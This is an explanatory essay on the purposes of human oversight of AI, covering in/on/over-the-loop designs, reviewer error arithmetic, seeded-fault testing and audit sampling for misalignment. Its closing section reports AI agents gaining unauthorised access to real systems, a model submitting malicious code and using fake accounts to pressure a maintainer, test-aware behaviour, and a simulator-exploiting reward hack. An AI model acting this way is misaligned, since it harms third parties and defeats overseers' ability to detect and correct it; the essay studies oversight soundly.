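# Why Humans Should Oversee AI: Five Reasons and the Oversight Each One Requires

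## What human oversight is and why its purpose matters

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it, or decide whether and how to use it. Governments, hospitals and armies rely on it, and a growing body of law requires it, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Advocates give at least five reasons for oversight: to catch the system's errors, to detect misalignment (an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend), to make someone accountable, to give decisions democratic legitimacy, and to preserve human skill. In practice, people reduce most of this to the advice to keep a "human in the loop".

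That advice settles little, as a case from the American state of Michigan shows. The state's benefits agency used a program called MIDAS to find fraud in unemployment insurance claims. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the program worked without any official taking part. It flagged claimants, sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, charged the claimants with fraud and, if they didn't answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong. Where an official had reviewed the case, 44 percent were wrong, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

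What the official needs, and whether the state should keep them in the role, depends on why they are there. If the job is to catch the program's mistakes, the official needs the claimant's file, time to read it and the power to drop the charge, and the state might reasonably move them to other work once mistakes become rare. If the official is there so that someone answers for the accusation, a low error rate is no reason to remove them. If Michigan wants to keep staff who can judge a fraud case without software, the official should probably work through some files before seeing the program's results. The state's commitment fits all three purposes, but it also fits an official who just clicks "approve" all day.

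Colorado's lawmakers were more careful. They require "meaningful human review" when a government agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal effects, and they define this as review by trained people with authority to alter the decision. But they left the purpose of the review unstated, and Crootof and colleagues can only suggest that concern about unequal treatment may have motivated the rule.

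### In, on and over the loop

Three arrangements for human oversight recur in the literature. A person *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. A person *on the loop* monitors a system that acts on its own and intervenes in exceptional cases. People *over the loop* set the system's goals and review its overall results. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, match each arrangement to a setting and a typical failure. Approving each case suits bail, diagnosis and large loans, but becomes rubber-stamping when the caseload is heavy. Monitoring suits fraud alerts and content moderation, but people lose attention and tire of alerts. Reviewing overall results suits the decision to deploy a system and works for any volume of cases, but reviewers notice harm to individuals late.

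The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are vague, so *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them with a causal test: would the process still produce a decision if the person did nothing? If not, the person is in the loop. If it would, the person is on the loop and can redirect a process that runs without them. The test separates two adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation. At level five, the computer acts if the human approves, so an absent-minded person halts everything. At level six, it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time, so the same person lets everything through.

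Baum and Laux also classify human intervention by when it happens. A person may intervene while the system runs, review logs afterwards and change how it behaves next time, or set limits in advance and revise them with experience. The last two come close to what other writers call "over the loop" oversight. One person can oversee a system in several of these ways at once. The driver of an automated car might have to confirm each lane change, be free to override the route, and set the emergency brake's sensitivity beforehand, since the brake acts too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment.

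The terms for human oversight are not used consistently. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) follows European guidance from 2019 in using "human-in-command" to mean that people hold ultimate authority over the system, while Crootof and colleagues count many people described as "on the loop" as "in the loop". The confusion is partly historical, since Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three separate fields that gave the human different roles. In aviation, the human's role was to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, it was to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, it was to give feedback for the system to learn from.

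Baum and Laux conclude from the causal test that, contrary to common usage, having to click "approve" on every case makes a person a working part of the process but not necessarily an overseer. An overseer, in their sense, is prepared and positioned to monitor the process and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. This seems right if the worry is risk, and it means that a well-run monitoring post can protect people better than a compulsory signature. The definition is less convincing for other purposes. A judge who must sign a sentence is also a necessary part of the process, and anyone who wants a named person to answer for the sentence will want that signature to be required.

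### Staffing, information and an end date

Choosing among the three arrangements leaves most of the design open, and three further choices determine much of the rest. *Staffing* covers who the overseers are, how many there are, what they know and whom they answer to. *Information access* covers what they can see, which might be single outputs, case files, system logs, the model's reasoning, training records or aggregate results. A *sunset condition* is a condition, stated in advance, under which a form of oversight shrinks or ends.

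All of these depend on the purpose of oversight, as does the overseer's power. Crootof and colleagues explain that an overseer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to justify the result to the person it affects needs insight into how the system reached it, but need not be able to change it. If an organisation only wants somebody to take the blame, a person with no power may be enough. They borrow the example of a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who can only tell angry customers that the computer will allow nothing else.

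Sunset conditions get the least attention of the three. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human approval of each decision as today's default, and many expected a move towards monitoring. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then, once confidence in the system had grown, to "incrementally release the human". A full sunset condition would also specify how much confidence is enough, how it is measured, and who decides. Another interviewee worked on defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. That requirement does not depend on technical performance, so no improvement in performance would release the human.

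### Nine roles and five reasons

Crootof and colleagues give the fullest list of roles a human in the loop might serve, distinguishing nine. They offer the list as illustrative and stress that one person often fills several roles at once. The right-hand column below matches their roles to the five reasons for oversight.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Nearest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, adjust for unusual cases, counteract bias | Catching errors |
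| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | Catching errors; partly misalignment |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Accountability; democratic legitimacy |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | Partly democratic legitimacy |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Accountability |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | None, though it can imitate any of them |
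| Friction | Slow the system down | None |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | None |
| Interface | Help other people use the system | None |

Some of these matches are loose. The corrective role covers more than the word "error" suggests. For example, a program may estimate the risk of an operation correctly for most patients and still mislead a doctor whose patient refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds. The dignitary role has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, a human shows respect by doing something useful, such as hearing an objection, which the other roles already cover. In the stronger version, a decision respects the person simply because a human made it, and none of the five reasons fully captures that.

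The remaining roles are friction, jobs and interface. Each can be a good reason to employ somebody. A regulator might require human approval of individual stock trades because humans are slow, and a tax adviser may be cheaper than software that ordinary people can use. These roles matter here mainly because they can be mistaken for others. Crootof and colleagues observe that professions often defend their jobs with arguments about error correction. If the real aim is to protect jobs, it is better to say so, because a regulator who believes the aim is accuracy may miss an alternative, such as demanding a more accurate program. Protecting jobs is also easily confused with preserving skill, but a person can keep a job for years while losing the ability to do the work unaided.

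Two of the reasons for oversight also have no matching role among the nine in *Humans in the Loop*. One is preserving skill, since the paper mentions "skill fade" only as a hazard of working alongside automation. The other is detecting misalignment, although *Humans in the Loop* does retell a story that illustrates the problem. A program learning to land a simulated plane on an aircraft carrier was supposed to use as little force as possible. It found that an enormous force would overflow the simulator's memory and register as a tiny one, so it crashed the plane and earned a perfect score. An overseer who saw only the scores would have thought the program was succeeding, when it had become very good at the wrong task. Looking for misalignment therefore requires different information from looking for ordinary mistakes.

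### The trap in dividing the work

Crootof and colleagues argue that dividing tasks by what people and machines each do well does not guarantee the strengths of both, and can add new problems. They call this natural way of choosing the human's task the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering lists of what "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". They agree that machines are better at repetitive work and that people are better at complex judgements of context, though in 2023 they qualified the latter with "at present".

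A car may follow a motorway well but cope badly with unidentified debris. The lists recommend handing control to the driver when debris appears, but a driver who has been sitting idle is not good at steering around it with milliseconds to spare. In sixteen known cases, Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off less than one second before a crash. The handover itself created a danger that neither the car nor the driver posed alone.

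The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors, is a similar case. The captain distrusted an error-prone navigation system and put it in manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer steering control between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide.

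The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that AI that supports people gives better results than either AI or people alone, and for a time teams of humans and machines did beat both at chess. Crootof and colleagues accept that such pairings can work. Accidents like those they collect show that a pairing can fail badly, but not how often it does. Still, comparing human and machine strengths is not enough to decide who should do a task. The designer also has to ask what a particular person will be able to do with the screen and the warning they are given. In the case of the car, the driver might need alerts and enough time to take in the road before taking control. The comparison also goes out of date as machines improve, and a role based only on it then loses its justification.

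### What makes an overseer effective

Once the task is clear, it is possible to say what the person needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are met:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button counts, unless it is broken.
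- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: the person can choose any course of action open to them and follow it through. Someone short of sleep may fail here, and so may anyone whose job is so dull that no normal mind could stay on it.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions might satisfy the other conditions and use them to do harm.

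Sterz and colleagues adopt an account of responsibility on which a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each a given setting demands.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, threatens several of these conditions at once. When a system is nearly always right, it makes sense to attend to something else, and this becomes a habit if nothing goes wrong for a while. Reliable systems are therefore the most likely to produce the bias, and laziness is not its main cause. A related problem affects AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve one request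 after another until they stop checking them closely.

A larger group reached a compatible definition at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity aimed at sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation assigns people to the work and trains them for it. The work consists of monitoring and intervening, with three levels of ambition. In a *handover*, people take control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, they spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. *Synergy* is the most demanding, because people must intervene on the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, well enough that they and the system together do better than either would alone.

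Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight across layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient (real-time oversight), a system designer watches for a decline in performance across many patients (systemic oversight), and a compliance officer requires retraining based on patient reports (compliance oversight). Their template for documenting each layer covers staffing and information in some detail. When they applied it to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The template has no heading for when oversight should end.

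Both groups take reducing risk as the aim of oversight. Sterz and colleagues explicitly set aside other possible aims (accuracy, trust, human autonomy and accountability) and see no obvious conflict between these and reducing risk. Gaube and colleagues measure success by a fall in the likelihood and severity of harm. This measure suits catching errors. It also suits detecting misalignment in principle, but a system with the wrong aims may cause no visible harm for a long time, and until it does, the measure will show little.

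The seminar's definition fits the remaining reasons less well. Someone who reviews a flawless system prevents no harm, but can still explain its decisions and answer for them. A contractor's employee could meet all four conditions without holding any authority from the public. A doctor who reads scans unaided to stay in practice may add a little risk today, but keeps the skill needed when the system fails. Stretching the word "risk" to cover unaccountable power and lost skill would make it unclear what to count, although the definition already includes risks to fundamental rights. If "risk" keeps its ordinary meaning, evidence that a reviewer no longer reduces harm becomes a reason to end the review, even if the reviewer was there for another purpose.

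## Oversight to catch errors

Catching errors is probably the most obvious reason for oversight. AI systems make mistakes, and a reviewer with different weaknesses will notice some of them. Noticing them early matters because a wrong decision often does damage that can't be repaired later.

Michigan's fraud-detection program did a lot of damage of this kind. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes to foreclosure, went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years after the program wrongly accused them. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them, who had waited nearly nine years. The state could refund the money it had seized, but that didn't undo the foreclosures. Having an official read the file and phone the claimant before the charge went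 out would have cost little by comparison.

### What Michigan's reviewers missed

The two error rates usually quoted for Michigan, 93 percent for findings made without an official and 44 percent for findings made with one, come from different reviews. The 93 percent comes from an early, partial check that found 20,965 of 22,427 findings to be mistaken, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The state later reviewed the rest. In the end it reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings the program had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

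The fairer comparison is therefore between 85 percent and 44 percent, but the two groups of cases may still have differed. The figures also leave out every charge that an investigator dropped, because the state re-examined only cases that had ended in a penalty.

Many findings were wrong even after a person had looked at them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), traces 72 percent of the reversals in these cases to the agency's practice of averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. This would make someone who earned all their wages in January and claimed benefits in March appear to have been working while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, but until then an investigator who followed it would have confirmed the program's mistake.

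The case for a second judge thus depends on the two judges having different weaknesses. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula from research on software faults. The chance that an error gets past both the system and its checker equals the system's average error rate times the checker's average miss rate, plus the covariance between the two. If a program errs in 10 percent of cases and its checker misses 40 percent of errors, 4 percent of cases end up wrong when the two fail independently. More end up wrong if both tend to fail on the same cases. Ghanem expects people to share fewer blind spots with an AI model than another AI model would, but treats this as something to measure in each pairing.

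### Three kinds of error

Crootof and colleagues divide the errors a reviewer might correct into factual errors, misfits with individual circumstances, and bias. A reviewer can identify a factual error, such as a mistake about whether a claimant worked that week, by checking the records or making a phone call. In a misfit, the output would be right for most people with the same data but is wrong for this person. Most of the people whom Michigan cleared of fraud had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to defraud the state. An official could only find that out by asking how the overpayment happened.

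Bias is harder to see in a single file. If a program wrongly accuses 8 percent of one group and 2 percent of another, each accusation may look like an ordinary mistake. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign the monitoring of group fairness to people who study aggregate results over days or weeks. Even a conscientious caseworker is badly placed to do this when reviewing one file at a time.

Reviewers can also introduce errors, and they have the most opportunity to do so in unusual cases. Almost every claimant has some unusual circumstance. Crootof and colleagues warn that a reviewer who adjusts for every such circumstance gives up the fairness of treating like cases alike, and may replace good decisions with bad ones.

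### When review reduces error

Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors (the detection rate) and replaces a share *f* of the correct outputs with wrong ones (the false override rate). After review, the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer added:

error after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

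Review helps only if this is smaller than *e*, which simplifies to:

*e*/(1 − *e*) > *f*/*d*

Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 5 percent of correct outputs. If the AI errs in 10 percent of cases, then out of 1,000 cases the reviewer fixes 60 of 100 errors and spoils 45 of 900 correct outputs. That leaves 85 errors, so review lowers the error rate from 10 to 8.5 percent. If the AI errs in only 2 percent of cases, the same reviewer fixes 12 of 20 errors and spoils 49 of 980 correct outputs, which raises the error rate to 5.7 percent. This reviewer reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above about 7.7 percent.

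The inequality holds for any second opinion. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives it for one AI model that revises its answers with another's help. When 95 percent of the first answers are correct, a reviser that makes more than one in 19 of them wrong does net harm even if it fixes every error. In one of Reitich's tests, the model Llama 3.2 received another model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers and changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones.

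The formula does not include the reviewer's error rate when working alone, so review can still reduce errors after the AI has become more accurate than people. Ending review at that point would be correct if reviewers ignored the AI and always substituted their own answer, since the error rate after review would then be their own. But reviewers intervene in only some cases. A clerk who would get 20 percent of claims wrong unaided may still be good at spotting misplaced decimal points, and can improve a program that errs in 5 percent of cases by correcting those mistakes and leaving everything else alone. Review can also add errors even when the reviewer is more accurate than the AI. Suppose the AI errs in 7 percent of cases and an expert would err in 6 percent. If the expert reviews the AI's output with the detection and override rates above, about 7.5 percent of cases end up wrong, which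 is worse than either would do alone.

### Caution and the cost of each mistake

A reviewer who objects more readily catches more errors but also wrongly overrides more correct outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies signal detection theory to the checking of AI-assisted work. The theory treats a reviewer's ability to distinguish errors from correct outputs, called sensitivity, and their readiness to object as separate quantities. Sensitivity is Φ⁻¹(*d*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*), where *d* is the share of errors caught, *f* is the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The reviewer in the example has a sensitivity of about 1.9. If they objected only when more confident, and so wrongly overrode just 1 percent of correct outputs, the theory predicts that they would catch about 33 percent of errors.

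| | Ready to object (*d* = 60%, *f* = 5%) | Slow to object (*d* = 33%, *f* = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error after review, AI errs in 10% of cases | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Error after review, AI errs in 2% of cases | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Break-even AI error rate | 7.7% | 2.9% |

The cautious reviewer does better at both error rates, despite catching little more than half as many errors. An organisation that finds its reviewers are doing net harm might therefore ask them to override the AI less often before it ends the review.

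So far every error has counted equally. That would be wrong in Michigan, where a missed error meant an innocent person had their wages seized, while a false override would have let someone keep money they had obtained by fraud. If a missed error does *L* times as much harm as a false override, review reduces total harm when *e*/(1 − *e*) exceeds *f*/(*dL*). With *L* at 10, the first reviewer's break-even point falls from 7.7 percent to about 0.8 percent. Review is then worth having at an AI error rate of 2 percent, even though it increases the number of errors. Irreversible harm is the strongest argument for review when it makes *L* large. But it can count against review in other settings, because a doctor who wrongly dismisses a correct cancer warning may do harm that nobody can undo.

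Checking also takes time. In a test of an AI reviewer that checked financial statements, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) set the time lost at three minutes for looking up one line and ten hours for letting an error through. On those figures, checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 4.5 percent.

### What the reviewer needs

Reviewers should be experts in the subject, because experts can recognise an output that is odd but correct and are less likely to override it by mistake. They also need enough time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

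The reviewer also needs the case file, and sometimes information that isn't in it. In Michigan, 15 percent of the reversals in staff-handled cases followed from new information that the agency got by contacting the claimant, and another 7.5 percent from documents that arrived after the decision. For software that reads financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a compact packet of evidence: the extracted value, an image of the place it came from, any rule used to convert it, and the system's confidence. One of the paper's examples is a payroll entry printed as "(480,000.00)", where the parentheses mark money going out. If the software drops them, the payment is recorded as money coming in, and a reviewer who sees only the extracted number can't detect the error.

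Evidence doesn't help much if people fail to look for the right thing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that would expose a particular fault. (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) surveys how errors enter and spread through long automated tasks.)

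As a further safeguard, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it and will tend to miss its errors. The best evidence that independent judgement helps is mixed. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used ten existing datasets to simulate an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks ties. In all ten, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. When the AI was wrong, however, the arrangement reached the right answer about 12 points less often than advised people did, because people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes independently, and the tie-breakers often did too.

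The gain came from the cases in which the AI was right, which were more common. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34 percent of the time, while tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71 percent of the cases where it was correct. Independent judgement therefore lowered the false override rate by enough to make up for a lower detection rate. That is worthwhile when all errors are equally serious, but not when missed errors are much worse. In that case, an organisation could still have reviewers commit to a judgement first, then show them the AI's output and its evidence, and send disagreements to a senior colleague instead of settling them by majority. Tie-breaking also adds work, since between 22 and 49 percent of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset.

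### Measuring the reviewer with seeded faults

This arithmetic is usable only if someone measures *d* and *f*. Lonkar proposes logging whether the reviewer corrected a machine error, accepted one, needlessly changed a correct output, or passed an unclear case to someone else. But in daily work nobody knows for certain which outputs were correct, and a count of overrides includes both good and bad ones. Comparing accuracy before and after review doesn't separate them either. Reitich re-examines a published test in which the AI model GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 problems and went from 191 right to 183. Those totals are possible whether the model fixed all nine of its original errors or none of them.

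*Seeded faults* solve this problem. The organisation plants known errors among real outputs, records how many the reviewer catches, and removes any the reviewer misses before they take effect. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends seeded faults where natural errors are too rare to test reviewers, and compares them to the simulated emergencies that nuclear reactor operators face when they requalify. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, suggests a version it calls "mystery shopping" in its *Human review* guidance, in which staff receive deliberately misleading information. Seeding can also test a whole chain of checks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies with both AI monitors and human reviewers measure the share of planted flaws, such as a hidden backdoor in code, that gets past both.

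The test needs correct cases as well as planted errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends including statements that are surprising but true, because a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a small test of this kind with 12 experts, who rated teaching videos first without and then with an AI's scores in view. Of those scores, 26 were planted errors. The experts also rated how far they agreed with each AI score. Given one planted error and one correct score picked at random, they would agree more with the correct one about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guesswork. The experts could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, but the break-even point depends on how often reviewers actually override each kind, which an organisation would have to count separately.

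Small samples give only rough estimates of *d* and *f*. If a reviewer wrongly overrides 5 of 100 correct cases, their true rate could plausibly be between 2 and 11 percent. With a detection rate of 60 percent, that puts the break-even point between about 3 and 16 percent. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the AI's own. Ghanem's remedy is to compare reviewers' miss rates on the two kinds. If reviewers miss the AI's own errors more often, they share some of its blind spots, and the test with planted errors overstates their detection rate.

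### Choosing which cases to review

Reviewing every case is often the wrong design, because errors tend to cluster. For example, a system might err in 1 percent of easy cases and 31 percent of hard ones. If one case in ten is hard, its overall error rate is 4 percent. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors but wrongly changes 5 percent of correct answers would raise that rate to 6.4 percent by checking every case, and lower it to 2.5 percent by checking only the hard ones. The experts in Faas and colleagues' workshops reached a similar view from experience, and preferred to review borderline answers and the AI's known weak spots.

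Selective review requires a way to tell which cases are hard, and reviewers usually rely on the system's own uncertainty. That uncertainty is a better guide in some systems than in others, and comparing their accuracy alone doesn't reveal the difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but people had to review 39.2 percent of cases for one and 29.6 percent for the other to reach the same reliability.

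A system's uncertainty does not help reviewers find the errors it makes confidently. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to direct human reviewers to likely payment errors in America's food-benefit programme. When the AI flagged only 60 percent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate through AI-directed review alone, and 25 did when ordinary review continued alongside it. Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, only 21 jurisdictions reached the target through AI-directed review alone, because the AI could not detect some types of error. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases is therefore still worthwhile.

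### When to stop

The sunset condition follows from the inequality. For each type of case, the organisation should decide in advance how bad a missed error is relative to a false override, and measure *d* and *f* with seeded faults. It should end case-by-case review of that type once the AI's measured error rate stays below the break-even point. A single average can hide large differences between types. Michigan, for example, might have stopped checking simple address matches years before it stopped checking judgments about whether claimants meant to cheat.

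*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that inspectors miss more errors as errors become rarer. Reviewers who lose practice may catch even fewer. Both effects raise the break-even point and strengthen the case for ending review, which is uncomfortable if the remaining errors are serious. Once review ends, the organisation still needs to audit a sample of cases, or it won't notice if a software update makes the AI worse.

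Human review could also end because something else does it better. The inequality applies equally to a human reviewer, a second AI model and a program that checks sums, so if catching errors is the only aim, the checker with the best results for its cost should be used. Ghanem accepts this for many tasks, but points out that every automatic check compares an output with a stated rule and cannot establish that the rule is right. In Michigan, a perfect wage checker would have confirmed the quarterly averages. The agency's investigators evidently let many of them through too, so catching this error required someone with the authority to question the rule.

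## Oversight to detect misalignment

A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers asked for, even when their request was sensible, and it often does most of its work well. Michigan's program, by contrast, correctly applied a wage rule that people had got wrong. People who want oversight to detect misalignment care less about how often a system is wrong than about what it is trying to do and what it would do with more opportunity. The concern is greatest for AI agents that can write code, move data and open accounts, because an agent with the wrong aims could take many harmful steps before anyone checked.

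### Why a low error rate is weak evidence about aims

Ordinary errors come from smudged scans, unusual wages and ambiguous questions. They are scattered, so someone who checks a fair sample of last month's cases can predict next month's error rate quite well. Misaligned conduct may follow a different pattern. It may be rare, because the situations that prompt it are rare, and it may be concentrated where the stakes are high, because breaking the rules gains little in routine work. It may also disappear when the system believes someone is testing it. All copies of a model share the same trained parameters, so if one copy would break the rules in some situation, the others probably would too.

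The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, separately lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as things that monitoring should detect. An error rate measures only the mistakes, so an agent that completes its task correctly by breaking into somebody else's computer would still count as a success.

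Suppose a system does something seriously wrong in 1 case in 10,000, and an auditor checks 1,000 cases chosen at random. The chance that none of the 1,000 contains the conduct is:

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

The audit therefore misses the conduct about 90 percent of the time. A system that handled a million cases a day would engage in it about 100 times a day. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor would need to review roughly 30,000 cases, or 60,000 if they recognised the conduct only half the time.

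Choosing the right cases helps more than adding cases. If the conduct occurs only in the 1 percent of cases with the highest stakes, its rate among those is 1 in 100, and reviewing about 300 of them gives the same 95 percent chance of finding it. But the auditor has to guess correctly which cases to review. If the system behaves well whenever it suspects a test, no number of tests will reveal the problem.

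Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work). These incidents were so rare that, if each took up one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 would have missed all three about 98 percent of the time.

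That scan also left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August, while gathering material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and found the fourth incident there. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, first flagging 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and then having Claude review those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

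The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on that model's sabotage risk and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January incident happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict METR's point about public use. But Anthropic didn't discover it until about five months after the review, which shows that the value of a clean record depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for incidents.

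| | Ordinary error | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| What an auditor compares | The output with the correct answer | The conduct with what people authorised |
| Where it occurs | Scattered across cases | Possibly only in rare, high-stakes situations |
| What a clean random sample suggests | The error rate is low | Little, unless the sample is huge or well aimed |
| Effect of a more capable system | Usually fewer errors | More harm if the aims are wrong |

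### The test incident of July 2026

Behaviour that is rare overall can be common in one setting. In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave them access to the real internet and disabled some safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. An auditor could have read a great deal of the model's ordinary work without suspecting how often this happened in the exercise.

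In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, but Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI's security team discovered the activity, which the model's score on the exercise would not have revealed, by noticing unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. They contained it within about an hour.

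*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why it happened. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

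The model could therefore identify the harm but went ahead anyway, which distinguishes this from a failure of ability. An examiner who only asked Mythos 5 whether such attacks were acceptable would have marked many of its answers correct. Its written reasoning is more informative, but an auditor can't simply trust that either. If a model attacks someone after writing that the person is probably simulated, that claim may be an honest mistake or a convenient excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat the undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment in both cases.

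Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. On this account, Mythos 5 pursued the exercise and gave far too little weight to everything else, but had no secret plan. This behavior is still misalignment, since nobody intended it, but it is milder than the long-term deception some researchers fear.

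In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Both explanations fit the test results, but they predict different behavior once the models believe the consequences are real, so more tests of the same kind can't settle the disagreement.

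### Who should look, and at what

Detecting misalignment takes fewer people than catching ordinary errors, but they need rarer skills. Ordinary errors require many reviewers because each case can go wrong in its own way. All copies of a model share their parameters, so one well-understood finding applies to every copy, and a small team can protect millions of users. The team should be independent of the people who build and sell the product, whose schedules and income depend on releasing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for evaluators whose expertise includes knowing how tests can mislead and who hold no equity in the company.

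Overseers need more than a case file to detect misalignment. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Auditors need training records to see which behaviour the developer rewarded. System logs and network traffic show what the model did, and its written reasoning gives some indication of how it chose. Overseers also need incident reports from everywhere the model is used, because a hospital that notices a strange action can't know on its own that a bank has noticed the same one.

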